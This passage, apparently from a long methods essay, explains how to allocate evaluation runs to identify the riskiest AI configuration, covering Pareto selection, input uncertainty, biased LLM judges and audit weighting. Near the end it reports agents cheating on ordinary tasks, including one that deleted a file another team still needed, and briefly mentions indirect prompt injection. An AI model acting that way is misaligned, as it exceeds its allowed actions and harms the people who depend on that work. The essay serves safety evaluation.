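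The evaluator can also report a subset that contains the riskiest candidate with a stated probability. One simple method gives each candidate a confidence interval and drops it if its upper limit is below another candidate's lower limit. Each upper limit need only be compared with the highest lower limit, so the work grows linearly with k, and Zhao and Eckman point out that workers can share it without losing screening power. With 400 runs per configuration and a highest observed failure rate of 30%, a 95% guarantee for 5,000 configurations would drop those with observed rates below about 12%. For five configurations, the cutoff would be about 20%. Screening a thousand times as many candidates therefore lowers the cutoff by about eight percentage points, although the subset may still be long.

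An evaluator who wants every configuration above a risk threshold doesn't need to compare the candidates with each other. Near-ties at the top no longer matter, but configurations close to the threshold remain hard to classify. Zhao and Eckman distinguish two guarantees for this goal. A system-wise guarantee gives each acceptable candidate (here, one above the threshold) at least a 95% chance of being kept. A set-wise guarantee gives a 95% chance of keeping all of them at once. If 20 configurations are above the threshold and each has an independent 95% chance of being kept, the chance of keeping all 20 is 36%.

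The stronger, set-wise guarantee requires more runs. Suppose the threshold is a 20% failure rate, and the evaluator wants enough runs to drop a configuration that is observed to fail 10% of the time. Under the system-wise guarantee, 50 runs per configuration are enough, because a configuration at the threshold has a 4.8% chance of failing five times or fewer. For 5,000 configurations, that is 250,000 runs. A set-wise guarantee for the same 5,000 can be met by reducing the chance of an observed failure rate of 10% or less to 0.001%, which takes about 260 runs per configuration, or 1.3 million in total. The system-wise guarantee is reasonable for building a list of configurations to investigate further, but a developer who plans to release every configuration that drops off the list needs the set-wise guarantee.

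## Selection with several objectives

A developer deciding which configuration to release usually cares about at least two measures, such as how often the configuration fails safety tests and how many useful tasks it completes. An evaluator looking for the riskiest configuration may track several harms that have no common unit, such as leaked private data and help with cyberattacks. Both must define a correct selection before allocating any runs.

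One option is to look for the best candidate on each objective separately, as Chen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) do in *Optimal Multi-Objective Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*. This would identify the riskiest configuration for each harm, but it would miss a configuration that comes a close second on all of them.

### Dominance and the Pareto set

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto set contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates. In a search for the riskiest configurations, "better" means more harmful, but the mathematics is the same.

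Suppose a developer is comparing four configurations, and each run consists of one useful task and one separate safety test.

| Configuration | Failure rate | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2% | 50% |
| Q | 8% | 66% |
| R | 11% | 55% |
| S | 20% | 85% |

Q dominates R because it fails less often and completes more tasks. Compared with any other alternative, P, Q and S each do better on at least one objective, so they form the Pareto set.

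Noisy results can cause two kinds of error. False exclusion leaves out a true member, for example if Q seems to fail less often than P and so appears to dominate it. False inclusion admits a non-member, for example if R seems to fail less often than Q. *Bi-objective Ranking and Selection Using Stochastic Kriging* (2022) notes that optimisation studies often treat the observed means as if they were the true means, so they can make both errors.

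### Multi-objective OCBA

The best-known procedure for this problem is multi-objective optimal computing budget allocation (MOCBA), which Lee, Chew and colleagues presented in *Finding the non-dominated Pareto set for multi-objective simulation models* (2010). Yoon and Bekker explain in *Single- and Multi-Objective Ranking and Selection Procedures in Simulation* (2017) that MOCBA calculates an upper bound on the probability of each kind of error and derives the allocation that minimises the bound. Like ordinary OCBA, it works in batches after a pilot stage.

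MOCBA targets one kind of error at a time and uses the two bounds to decide which. With 500 runs of each configuration in the example, R has about a 5% chance of entering the set, and false exclusions are very unlikely, so the next batch should go mainly to Q and R. MOCBA also treats the objectives as independent, which is reasonable when tasks and safety tests are separate. It is less so when a single agent run supplies both scores, because a refusal lowers both completion and failure.

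### Why the exact allocation is hard to compute

Feldman and Hunter (2018), in *SCORE Allocations for Bi-objective Ranking and Selection*, apply large-deviations theory to both errors at once and maximize the smallest exponent, as with a single objective.

False exclusions are easy to analyse because each involves one member appearing to dominate another. False inclusions are harder because the non-member has to appear to beat each member on at least one objective. With two objectives, Feldman and Hunter simplify this using corner points, which they call phantom Pareto systems. When the members are sorted by failure rate, each neighbouring pair defines a corner that combines the pair's worse failure rate with its worse completion rate. P and Q give a corner at 8% failure and 50% completion, while Q and S give one at 20% and 66%. Two more corners lie beyond the ends of the list. A non-member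 enters the estimated set exactly when it appears to dominate a corner. R is most likely to enter by appearing to dominate the corner between P and Q, because it already completes more than 50% of tasks and only its failure rate has to look lower than 8%.

Even with this simplification, 1,000 candidates, five of them in the Pareto set, require 5,990 exponents. Finding each exponent requires solving its own minimisation problem, and all of them change whenever the allocation changes.

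With three or more objectives, the corners no longer give the exact answer, because noise can also change the order of the members. In *Multi-objective Ranking and Selection* (2018), Applegate, Feldman and colleagues derive the exact exponent by listing every combination of objectives on which a non-member could beat the members. With d objectives and p members, each non-member has dᵖ combinations. If there are three objectives and ten of thirty candidates are members, the procedure must compute 20 × 3¹⁰, or about 1.2 million, exponents. A sequential procedure would have to solve this problem again after every batch.

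### The SCORE approximation

SCORE (Sampling Criteria for Optimization using Rate Estimators) replaces most of this calculation with a distance:

1. For each non-member, find the squared distance to the nearest corner, measured in standard deviations. This is its score.
2. Divide the non-members' runs in inverse proportion to their scores.
3. Solve a small optimisation problem for the members' shares, considering every pair of members but only the one or two closest non-members at each corner.

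This is justified in the limit where the number of non-members, m, grows while the Pareto set stays fixed. Each non-member's share of the budget shrinks as 1/m, but each member's share shrinks only as 1/√m. Members get so many more runs that the corners are effectively known, much as OCBA treats the leader's mean as known. False inclusions alone then determine the optimal allocation, because members with so many runs rarely appear to dominate one another.

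Feldman and Hunter compared allocations on ten random two-objective problems of each size, using the true means and variances. The table gives the average exponent per 10,000 runs and, in brackets, the average time to calculate the allocation once.

| Candidates | Exact | SCORE | MOCBA | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55.0 (0.07 s) | 52.5 (0.04 s) | 0.04 (0.01 s) | 13.4 |
| 500 | 1.65 (43 s) | 1.46 (0.08 s) | 0.13 (0.4 s) | 0.02 |
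| 1,000 | 0.95 (18 min) | 0.82 (0.13 s) | 0.02 (1.7 s) | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | over 6 hours | 0.11 (0.9 s) | 0.0002 (2.9 min) | 0.0006 |

MOCBA's exponents are low partly because its formulas sometimes give a candidate no runs, which makes the exponent zero. When Feldman and Hunter ran sequential versions on problems with 100 candidates, SCORE, MOCBA and the exact allocation misclassified similar shares of the candidates. MOCBA was particularly good at avoiding false exclusions but worse at avoiding false inclusions. Here too, the exponent is a poor predictor of errors at realistic budgets.

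For three or more objectives, Applegate and colleagues offer MO-SCORE and a faster version, iMO-SCORE, which treats the objectives as independent. On problems with ten candidates and three objectives, MO-SCORE reached 97% of the best exponent in 0.03 seconds, compared with 104 seconds for the exact calculation. With 10,000 candidates and ten members in the Pareto set, it took 0.64 seconds, while MOCBA took 25 minutes. MOCBA is faster when the Pareto set is large. With five objectives and 2,000 candidates, a typical problem had 356 members and 5,618 corners, and iMO-SCORE took over 13 minutes, while MOCBA took less than two.

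Applegate and colleagues also ran sequential tests on 25 candidates with three objectives. MO-SCORE made slightly fewer errors than MOCBA at budgets of up to 2,000 runs. With much larger budgets, MOCBA's allocation became worse than an equal split, apparently because both its error bounds had rounded to zero and it then tried to reduce only false exclusions. Its actual error was also close to zero by then, so the difference hardly matters in practice.

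### Selecting under a limit

A developer who needs to release one configuration could instead set a limit on the failure rate and choose the most capable configuration that meets it. With a limit of 10%, the correct selection is Q. Each configuration can cause a different mistake:

- Q might appear to break the limit, although its true rate is two points below it.
- P meets the limit, so the only danger is that it appears to complete more tasks than Q.
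- S completes more tasks than Q, so the only danger is that it appears to meet the limit.
- R would have to appear to meet the limit and to complete more tasks than Q, both at once.

Applegate and colleagues credit Hunter and Pasupathy (2013) with the exact allocation for problems of this kind with independent measures. Pasupathy and colleagues (2015) allowed for dependence and derived the SCORE approximation for large numbers of candidates. As the number of candidates grows, the best candidate's share again shrinks with the square root of that number, much more slowly than the others' shares.

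The next table applies the same large-deviations reasoning to 2,000 runs of the four configurations. It includes a weighted sum, task completion minus failure rate, which selects S. The errors are calculated with the normal approximation.

| Goal | Correct answer | P | Q | R | S | Error, equal split | Error, this allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto set | P, Q and S | 51 | 879 | 1,013 | 57 | 5% | 4% |
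| Most capable with failures under 10% | Q | 88 | 1,583 | 191 | 138 | 5% | 0.6% |
| Completion minus failure rate | S | 79 | 934 | 64 | 923 | 2% | 0.8% |

For the Pareto set, more than half the runs go to R because its failure rate is only three points above Q's, even though R is the one configuration the developer has no reason to release. Under the limit, nearly 80% go to Q to check that it meets the limit. The weighted sum requires a close comparison between Q and S. An evaluator who collects data for one goal and later switches to another may therefore have run the wrong configurations.

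The Pareto allocation improves little on an equal split because it gives P and S too few runs for this budget. Giving each 120 runs reduces the error to below 2%.

Each run in this example includes both a task and a safety test, which is wasteful under a limit because S needs only safety tests and P needs only tasks. If the two cost the same and the evaluator can run them separately, about 69% of tests should be safety tests, mostly on Q, to check the limit, and the other 31% should compare task completion. This reduces the number of tests by more than a third while achieving the same exponent.

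Zhao and Eckman describe several fixed-precision procedures that first discard candidates which clearly break the limit and then compare the rest, dividing the permitted error between the two stages.

### Screening on several measures

Zhao and Eckman's one-shot method, published in September 2026, uses runs the evaluator has already collected. It calculates lower and upper confidence limits for every measure of every candidate. To test a candidate for the Pareto set, it gives that candidate the most favourable values within its limits and all the others their least favourable ones. The method drops the candidate if another still dominates it.

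When there is a limit on failures, the method drops a candidate if even the lower confidence bound on its failure rate exceeds that limit. It also drops a candidate if its highest plausible capability is below the lowest plausible capability of another candidate that certainly meets the limit. Both versions can give the set-wise guarantee, which covers all the correct candidates at once. Zhao and Eckman believe these are the first one-shot procedures with such guarantees for these two problems.

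With 500 runs of each of the four configurations and 95% confidence, the Pareto version drops none of them. It would need about 2,800 runs of each to drop R. The version with a 10% limit on the failure rate drops S immediately, because the lower confidence limit on S's failure rate is at least 15%.

Zhao and Eckman found a similar contrast in tests on 1,001 designs of a queueing network, with 50 runs of each design and 1,000 repetitions. With a limit on waiting time, the new method kept 54 designs on average and always kept the best one. A heuristic based on resampling the data kept only 12, but these included the best design in fewer than 10% of repetitions. For the Pareto set, which had 72 members, the new method kept about 740 designs. A competing method based on likelihood ratios kept 677, but its 1,000 repetitions took nine hours on a 48-core machine, while the new method took less than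 0.01 seconds per repetition. So many designs remained because a large number were close to the edge of the Pareto set.

### Who chooses the trade-off

A weighted sum turns several objectives into one, so all the single-objective procedures apply. But the weight is a value judgement. Subtracting the failure rate from the completion rate treats one extra failure as cancelling one extra completed task. If a failure counts as much as w completed tasks, S is best when w is below 1.58, Q is best between 1.58 and 2.67, and P is best above 2.67. Readers who are told only the winner can't see how much the result depends on w.

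Weighted sums can also miss a sensible compromise. If Q completed 60% of tasks instead of 66%, it would still be in the Pareto set and still be the most capable configuration under the 10% limit, but no value of w would select it because either P or S would always score higher.

Procedures from the 1980s worked with any preference rule the experimenter could write down. According to Yoon and Bekker, these procedures guaranteed the preferred candidate only when the true means were at least a chosen distance from the point where the preference would switch. In the example, a developer with w = 1.6 would be very close to such a point and would need far more runs than one with w = 1.

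Reporting the Pareto set avoids choosing a weight, but somebody still has to choose a configuration from it. The set becomes less useful as objectives are added, because almost every candidate is likely to do well on at least one of them. In Applegate and colleagues' randomly generated problems with 50 candidates, the typical Pareto set had 21 members with four objectives and 30 with five. An evaluator tracking five harms could use the whole budget and rule out fewer than half the configurations.

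For a release decision, a limit on failures seems the better default. It is also a value judgement, but a developer can state it in a sentence and outsiders can dispute it. The evaluator can publish the estimated rates alongside the limit so readers can see what a stricter one would change. With a limit of 5%, for example, the choice would be P, whose task completion rate is 16 percentage points lower.

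## Uncertainty about the test distribution and the scoring

A failure rate is an average over a mix of test items, and the procedures described so far take that mix as given. Suppose model M fails on 10% of chat prompts and 20% of agentic prompts, which ask the model to carry out a task with tools. Model N fails on 4% of chat prompts and 29% of agentic ones. If 20% of prompts are agentic, M fails on 12% of prompts overall and N on 9%. If 60% are agentic, M fails on 16% and N on 19%. The ranking switches when the agentic share of prompts passes 40%.

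Now suppose that 60% of real use is agentic but only 20% of the test is. N is the riskier model in real use, but extra runs make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. The evaluator selects N 24% of the time with 100 runs of each model, 1.4% with 1,000, and practically never with 10,000.

Simulation researchers call this kind of error "input uncertainty" because it comes from not knowing the input distribution. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Ranking and Selection with Simultaneous Input Data Collection*, call an estimated distribution acceptable if the true best candidate is still the best under it. If it isn't acceptable, no number of runs will reveal the true best candidate.

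An evaluator who records results separately for each type of prompt can reweight them after learning that real use is, say, 60% agentic. With 1,000 runs of each model, reweighting identifies N about 87% of the time, compared with about 96% for a new test of the same size with the right mix. Reweighting can't help with a type of prompt that the test left out.

### Why a guarantee can become unattainable

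The evaluator usually has to estimate the mix from a sample of real use. Suppose the true agentic share is 45%, so N is riskier by 0.75 percentage points, and the evaluator has logs of 100 real requests. The share in the logs will fall below 40% about 16% of the time. Even with unlimited runs, the probability of correct selection (PCS) therefore can't exceed about 84%. Raising that limit to 95% takes about 270 logged requests.

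According to *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best* (Fan, Hong and Zhang, 2019), Song, Nelson and Hong found in 2015 that this problem can make indifference-zone procedures lose their guarantee of correct selection for some sets of candidates. Keeping the guarantee requires a larger indifference zone. With 100 logged requests, a 95% guarantee for M and N can't cover leads smaller than about 1.2 percentage points, however many runs the evaluator makes.

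Some of the error cancels when the candidates have the same inputs, much as it does when they share test items. Moving from all chat to all agentic prompts raises M's failure rate by 10 points and N's by 25, but only the 15-point difference affects the comparison. Two models whose failure rates changed by the same amount would keep their order under any mix.

### Selecting when several distributions are plausible

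If the evaluator can't settle on one distribution, they have to redefine "riskiest". The next table gives the failure rates of three candidates under three usage scenarios, along with the probability the evaluator assigns to each scenario.

| Candidate | Mostly chat (40%) | Mostly coding (30%) | Mostly web browsing (30%) | Average | Highest | Chance of being the riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
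| U | 11% | 11% | 15% | 12.2% | 15% | 0% |
| V | 12% | 12% | 2% | 9.0% | 12% | 70% |
| W | 2% | 2% | 30% | 10.4% | 30% | 30% |

U has the highest average failure rate, although it isn't the riskiest candidate in any scenario. V is the most likely to be the riskiest, and W has the highest failure rate in any single scenario.

*Subset Selection for Simulations Accounting for Input Uncertainty* (Corlu and Biller, 2015) averages over the plausible distributions. Averaging reduces each candidate to a single number, so the usual procedures apply, but the answer depends on the scenario probabilities. If web browsing had a probability of 50% instead of 30%, and the other two scenarios had 25% each, W would have the highest average. Other researchers replace the average with a tail measure such as CVaR. They apply it to the spread of a candidate's mean across scenarios, not to the spread of harm within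 a single scenario.

The worst-case approach does not require probabilities for the possible distributions. Fan and colleagues assume a finite set of plausible distributions and select the candidate whose worst mean over that set is best. One example is scheduling surgery at a large Chinese hospital, where no surgeon had performed any one type of operation more than 138 times in a year. Standard tests could not rule out either of two distribution families for the length of an operation, and the choice between such families can greatly change how queues behave.

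Their procedures redefine the indifference zone as a difference between worst-case means and guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the selected candidate's worst-case mean is within δ of the best. This guarantee holds at any sample size for the two-stage version, but only in the limit for the sequential version. It takes the set of distributions as given, so it doesn't cover performance in real use if the set omits the true distribution. Gao, Xiao and colleagues brought the problem into OCBA in *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation with Input Uncertainty* (2016), and their 2017 robust OCBA also compares candidates by worst case.

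These methods suit a developer who wants the safest candidate, which in the table would be V. Its failure rate never exceeds 12%, even though it is also the most likely to be the riskiest. An evaluator looking for the riskiest candidate can't just reverse the sign, because the procedure would then select U, which has the highest failure rate in its safest scenario. To find W, which has the highest failure rate in any scenario, the evaluator can treat the nine pairs of candidate and scenario as separate candidates and use any ordinary procedure.

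Kim, Kim and Song (2022), in *Selection of the Most Probable Best*, select the candidate with the largest probability of being the best, which here is V. This requires selecting the best candidate in each scenario and then adding up the probabilities of the scenarios that each candidate wins. A mistake about web browsing couldn't change the answer, because V would still have 70%. Mistaking U for the riskiest candidate under mostly chat would change it, since U would then have 40% and V only 30%. Kim and colleagues derive an allocation that accounts for how much a mistake in each scenario matters.

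Like PCS, their criterion ignores the size of the gaps. V beats U by one point in two scenarios and trails it by 13 in the third. Telling V and U apart in the mostly-chat scenario with 95% reliability would take about 5,500 runs of each, even though a one-point difference would hardly matter.

Fan and colleagues recommend looking at both the worst case and the average, and don't claim that the worst case is the better criterion. For AI testing, the scenario table is probably the most useful thing to publish, since a developer who knows that a product will mostly browse the web can see from it that W is the problem.

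### Dividing effort between usage data and runs

Collecting data on real use costs money too, so the evaluator has to decide how much of it to collect. Wang and Zhou give a formula for the variance of an estimated difference when data and runs accumulate together. For M and N, with L logged requests and n runs of each model, it is approximately

2g/L + (σ_M² + σ_N²)/n, where g = 0.15² × s(1 − s)

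and s is the agentic share. The 0.15 is the difference in how strongly the two models respond to the share. The factor of 2 arises because the procedure keeps runs that it made under earlier, rougher estimates of the mix. Reweighting all runs to the latest estimate would remove it.

With s = 0.6, 100 logged requests and 1,000 runs of each model, the data term is 0.000108 and the run term is 0.000288, so runs are still the larger source of error. With 10,000 runs of each model, the run term falls to 0.000029, and more runs would barely reduce the total error. If a logged request costs as much as a run, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to collect about 270 requests for every 1,000 runs of each model, or about 2,700 if a request costs a hundredth as much.

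Wang and Zhou assume that the budgets for data collection and simulation are separate, as when specialists conduct surveys while computers run simulations. Their procedure first divides the data budget among the unknown input distributions so that the estimate becomes acceptable as fast as possible. It then allocates runs by balance conditions like those of Glynn and Juneja, with the data term added to the variance of each comparison. On a problem with 21 candidates and six unknown distributions, its PCS after 400 stages was about 0.95, compared with 0.81 for a method that collects all its data before starting the main runs and 0.70 for an equal split. But in an inventory problem with four sources of demand, the data-first method nearly matched it, at 0.97 to 0.98.

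Song and Kim (2025), in *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection*, divide a single budget between collecting input data and simulation runs. Their method considers a finite set of possible input distributions. Under some of them, the true best candidate would lose. Only data can rule these out, because runs would confirm the wrong winner. Under the rest, runs can help identify the best candidate. A linear program balances the need for data against the need for runs, and eventually gives almost no runs to the first group of distributions.

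Song and Kim's basic test had ten candidates, two data sources and a budget of 4,000, with an observation and a run each using the same amount of the budget. The best version of their method used about half the budget on data and selected correctly 98.1% of the time, compared with 96.7% for an existing Bayesian method. The right split depends on the problem, and when the runs were less noisy, especially near the true distribution, the method used over 60% of the budget on data.

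*Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection* lists both papers among those whose goal is the allocation with the largest exponent, so the danger of a small pilot probably applies to them too. A new kind of AI product also has no usage logs before release. The evaluator might use logs from an earlier product, but these could differ systematically from future use, and collecting more of them wouldn't remove the difference.

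### Errors in scoring

An automated judge can cause the same trouble as a wrong test distribution. Suppose the judge flags 70% of real failures and wrongly flags 10% of passes, which are the error rates in an example by Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. A candidate with true failure rate p then has an expected flagged rate of

0.10 + 0.60p.

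In the running example with five configurations, A's rate of 30% becomes 28% and B's 24% becomes 24.4%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 6 points to 3.6, so separating the two takes about 2.7 times as many runs. Inverting the formula recovers the true rates. Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates from human-labelled examples. For this judge, they calculate that about 200 labelled examples can narrow a 95% confidence interval to less than 10 percentage points, even when the number of judged runs is practically unlimited.

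The order may change if the judge's accuracy differs between candidates. If the judge catches 95% of B's failures but still only 70% of A's, it flags 30.4% of B's runs and B looks riskier than A. Judging more runs would make this wrong ranking more likely.

In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) explain how such differences can arise even when the judge doesn't know which agent it is scoring. They cite an analysis of web-agent runs with expert labels, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. If success means a completed attack, an agent that attacks over many steps would look safer than it is.

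A single correction for all agents doesn't solve this. Ameur and colleagues prove that it reverses the order of two agents exactly when the difference between the biases left after correction exceeds the true gap and favours the worse agent. In their simulation with four agents, a shared correction never recovered the full ranking in 250 attempts, even with the exact average error rates for the calibration data. Majority voting over repeated judgements doesn't always help either, because it increases the error rate where the judge is wrong more than half the time.

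Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, prove that if the judge's bias is unknown and can differ between candidates, no procedure that uses only the judge's scores can guarantee finding the best candidate, however many scores it collects. For example, flagged rates of 28% for A and 30.4% for B could come from the biased judge just described, in which case A is riskier, or from a perfect judge, in which case B is riskier, and the scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

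People therefore have to check some of the runs, and how they choose them affects the failure rate they find. Suppose A fails in 300 of 1,000 runs. The judge flags 210 of these failures and 70 passes, and misses the other 90 failures. Human auditors check half the flagged runs and a tenth of the rest. On average they check 212 runs and find 114 failures, a rate of 54% instead of the true 30%, because they mostly check runs the judge flagged. Checking more runs in the same proportions would not remove this bias.

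Ao and colleagues correct it by weighting each audit by one over its probability. The 35 false alarms that the auditors find count as 70, and the 9 missed failures count as 90. The estimate is then 280 − 70 + 90 = 300 failures, which is the true number. Every run needs some chance of an audit, or a whole class of missed failures could stay hidden. The correction also adds noise, because the estimate depends on which missed failures happen to be audited. In this example, that adds a standard deviation of nearly 3 percentage points, which is large compared with the 6-point gap between A and B.

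Ao and colleagues' fixed-precision procedure, PP-LUCB, runs the candidates still in contention and concentrates audits where the judge is least reliable. On synthetic problems, it cut the total cost by 48% to 50% compared with auditing all runs at the same rate. On a task of classifying customer-support tickets, it identified the best model in all 40 trials and reduced the audit cost by 90%. In tests by Ameur and colleagues, random audits with this kind of weighting had a bias below 0.003 for every agent, whereas the shared correction was off by as much as 0.245.

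In a November 2026 version of their paper, Ao and colleagues add that one human label can sometimes score several candidates at once. If a person records what a customer wanted, that label can be used to check which of five systems understood the request. Safety evaluators could reuse one label across systems this way for questions with a fixed answer, but someone would still have to read each agent's actions separately to judge whether they were harmful.

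### Rankings that depend on the test settings

The ranking of models can also depend on the test settings. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four open-weight models with limits of 64 to 4,096 generated tokens per answer. The top-ranked model changed with the limit on all three benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62% to 49% at 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS 20B was first at 4,096 tokens with 95%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smallest model led at 512 tokens and LLaMA-3.3 70B led at 1,024. GPT-OSS 20B was first at 4,096, but its lead of one point on 198 questions was well within the noise.

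Some of these changes happened because an answer that hit the limit counted as wrong, which penalised models that write long answers. At a limit of 4,096 tokens on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GPT-OSS 20B led when all the problems counted, but Qwen-3 32B led on those that all four models had finished. Even after Guedes de Souza and Panisson excluded unfinished answers, models sometimes went from a correct answer to a wrong one under a longer limit. This happened at least once on between 3% and 19% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark.

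In a risk test, a low limit could make a dangerous agent look safe by cutting it off before it completes an attack. The evaluator can treat each limit as another scenario, alongside the mix of prompts, and do some runs at the largest limit real users could afford.

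## Finding the riskiest AI system with a fixed number of runs

Researchers have tried several selection procedures on language models, nearly always to find the most accurate model or prompt. Their trials show how many runs an evaluator can save, but some of the savings depend on conditions that may not hold in a search for the highest failure rate.

### Trials on language models

Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, tested two algorithms on six tables of results, each covering 103 to 205 models or prompts and 784 to 1,546 test items. One was UCB-E, the confidence-bound algorithm of Audibert and colleagues. The other, UCB-E-LRF, adds low-rank factorization, which assumes that a few hidden traits of each candidate and each item explain most of the results, and uses those traits to predict the untested ones. If one trait explained everything, m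 + n − 1 results would be enough to fill in the whole table for m candidates and n items. UCB-E-LRF fits several prediction models, leaving out some results at random each time, and runs the chosen candidate on the item where their predictions differ most.

These algorithms found the best candidate with 5–15% of the usual evaluations, while splitting evaluations equally needed at least 90% on some tables. Plain UCB-E did better when the best candidate was well ahead, and the predictions helped more when the top candidates were close.

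An evaluator with only a few candidates should expect a smaller saving, because much of the saving comes from dropping dozens of weak candidates early. In the running example, Sequential Halving achieves a 0.6% error with 2,000 runs, about 40% fewer than the roughly 3,400 an equal split would need.

Some models also cost far more to run than others. GittinsEval, the Bayesian method of Xie and colleagues, accounts for this by calculating an index for each configuration. The index is how high a guaranteed alternative would have to score for further runs of the configuration to stop being worth their cost. It is higher for configurations that look promising, are still uncertain or are cheap to run. The method always runs the configuration with the highest index. After 1–2% of the cost of a full evaluation, the configuration it selected was often almost as good as the best. Its stopping rule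 typically ended sampling at 1–10% of the full cost, but the evaluator has to decide how much a given gain in accuracy is worth spending.

GittinsEval selects the configuration with the highest estimated score minus one standard deviation, to avoid recommending one that was merely lucky. This caution could be wrong when searching for the riskiest system. If A's estimated failure rate is 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and B's is 28% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the rule selects B.

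Sometimes the main expense is human judgement. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) presents Select-LLM, a method for choosing which questions people should annotate after every model has answered all of them. It picks the question on which the models most likely to be best give the least similar answers. Across 23 datasets and 156 models, it needed up to 81.8% fewer annotations than the strongest alternative. It doesn't save any model runs, and it scores answers by their similarity to a reference answer, which many safety tests don't have.

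Other evaluators ask people which of two responses is better. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that produces a full ranking this way with about 7–22% of the total evaluation budget. For each pair of models, the algorithm places imaginary bets that each model is the better one, starting with one unit of money per model. Bets on the worse model don't make money on average, so the chance that they ever turn one unit into 1/α is at most α. The evaluator can therefore check the totals after every judgement and stop comparing the pair once either reaches 1/α.

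A full ranking doesn't always exist. In one set of human preferences that Gharat and colleagues examined, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every dataset they checked still had one model that beat all the others. Ranking systems by failure rate can't produce a cycle like this, because each system's failure rate is a single number.

### How PULSE corrects its predictions

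PULSE, the method of Tolochinsky and colleagues, combines UCB-E with low-rank predictions without assuming the predictions are accurate. It estimates the test items' traits from older models' results and then keeps those traits fixed. As results for a new model arrive, it updates that model's traits and predicts its remaining scores.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and a configuration has failed 30 of the 100 it has attempted. The predictions imply 180 failures on the other 900, which would make the failure rate 21%. PULSE then runs the configuration on a random batch of untested items, say 50. The predictions imply 10 failures in this batch, but 15 occur, so the predictions are too low by 0.10 per item. Over 900 items, that adds 90 failures, and the corrected estimate is

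(30 + 180 + 90) / 1,000 = 30%.

The correction removes the bias on average, even when the predictions are poor, because the batch is a random sample of the untested items. PULSE averages the corrected estimates from all of a model's batches.

Poor predictions can still add noise, so PULSE uses earlier results to choose a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the predictions by it. With the best weight, the variance is at most 1 − ρ² times the variance without predictions, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual scores on the untested items. A correlation of 0.7 therefore cuts the variance by about half or more, but a correlation of 0.3 may cut it by only 9%.

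Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on two benchmarks. They learned the item traits from the results of about 2,200 older models and used about 2,200 newer ones as candidates. They also built sets of 1,000 candidates in which the best model led by about 1, 2 or 3 percentage points. To find the best model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E. A version that treated the predictions as real scores did worst throughout, worse even than plain UCB-E. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm also uses uncorrected predictions, but it chooses the most uncertain items instead of random ones, which may be why it did better.

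### What carries over to failure rates

An evaluator can count failures as successes and use UCB-E, PULSE or GittinsEval unchanged, but the savings may shrink.

PULSE learned its item traits from the results of thousands of earlier models on the same test. A new safety test has no such results. Synchronized Successive Rejects shares items among candidates, which doesn't require data from earlier models.

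Predictions also help much less when failures are rare. Suppose half the items have a 2% chance of causing a failure and the others have none. Even knowing each item's exact chance would reduce the variance by only 1%, because most of the uncertainty is about which of the risky items will cause a failure.

The trials also used one stored result for each model and item, so running every model on every item gave the exact answer. But agents' results vary between attempts, so running a full safety test once still leaves some noise in the scores.

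### Ordering the worst models on a public tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark scores 20 models by their average cheating rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The second-worst model was xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9%.

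If these were the true rates, putting the two worst models in the right order with 95% probability would take

1.645² × (0.509 × 0.491 + 0.628 × 0.372) / 0.119² ≈ 92

independent runs of each. The safest models are much harder to order. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at 0.8% and 1.1%, would need about 5,700 runs each.

According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, or at least 125 runs per model. The runs aren't independent, so they may not be enough to rank the two worst models, even though 125 looks like plenty. Suppose 30% of a run's variance comes from differences between scenarios. By the formula for repeated attempts, 125 runs are then equivalent to only 57 independent ones, and repeating the 25 scenarios more times could never raise that number above 83. If each model had faced a separate set of scenarios, the two would then be ranked in the right order about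 90% of the time. All the models faced the same scenarios, so some of the chance variation cancels when they are compared. If the two models' underlying cheating rates have a correlation of 0.5 across scenarios, the figure rises to 94%.

The 25 scenarios also come from only 11 environments, and scenarios from the same environment are probably similar, which would weaken the evidence further. More repeats would settle which model cheats more on these scenarios, but we would need new scenarios to learn whether the same is true of agents' work in general.

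Running every model equally often makes sense for a public league table, but it wastes runs when the goal is to find the riskiest model. OCBA's formula would give Grok 4.7 over 800 times as many runs as GPT-6.2 Astra, because only Grok is anywhere near the top of the risk ranking.

### A protocol

The following plan uses the five configurations and 2,000 runs of the running example.

1. **Define the candidates and the risk.** Record each configuration's model version, prompts, tools and limits. Decide what counts as a failure, and whether to compare average rates, tail harm or something else. Faisal reports that the order on Gray Swan's tracker changes for indirect prompt injection (attacks hidden in material that an agent reads), where Google's newest models were among the strongest. "Riskiest" therefore has no clear meaning until the evaluator names a risk.
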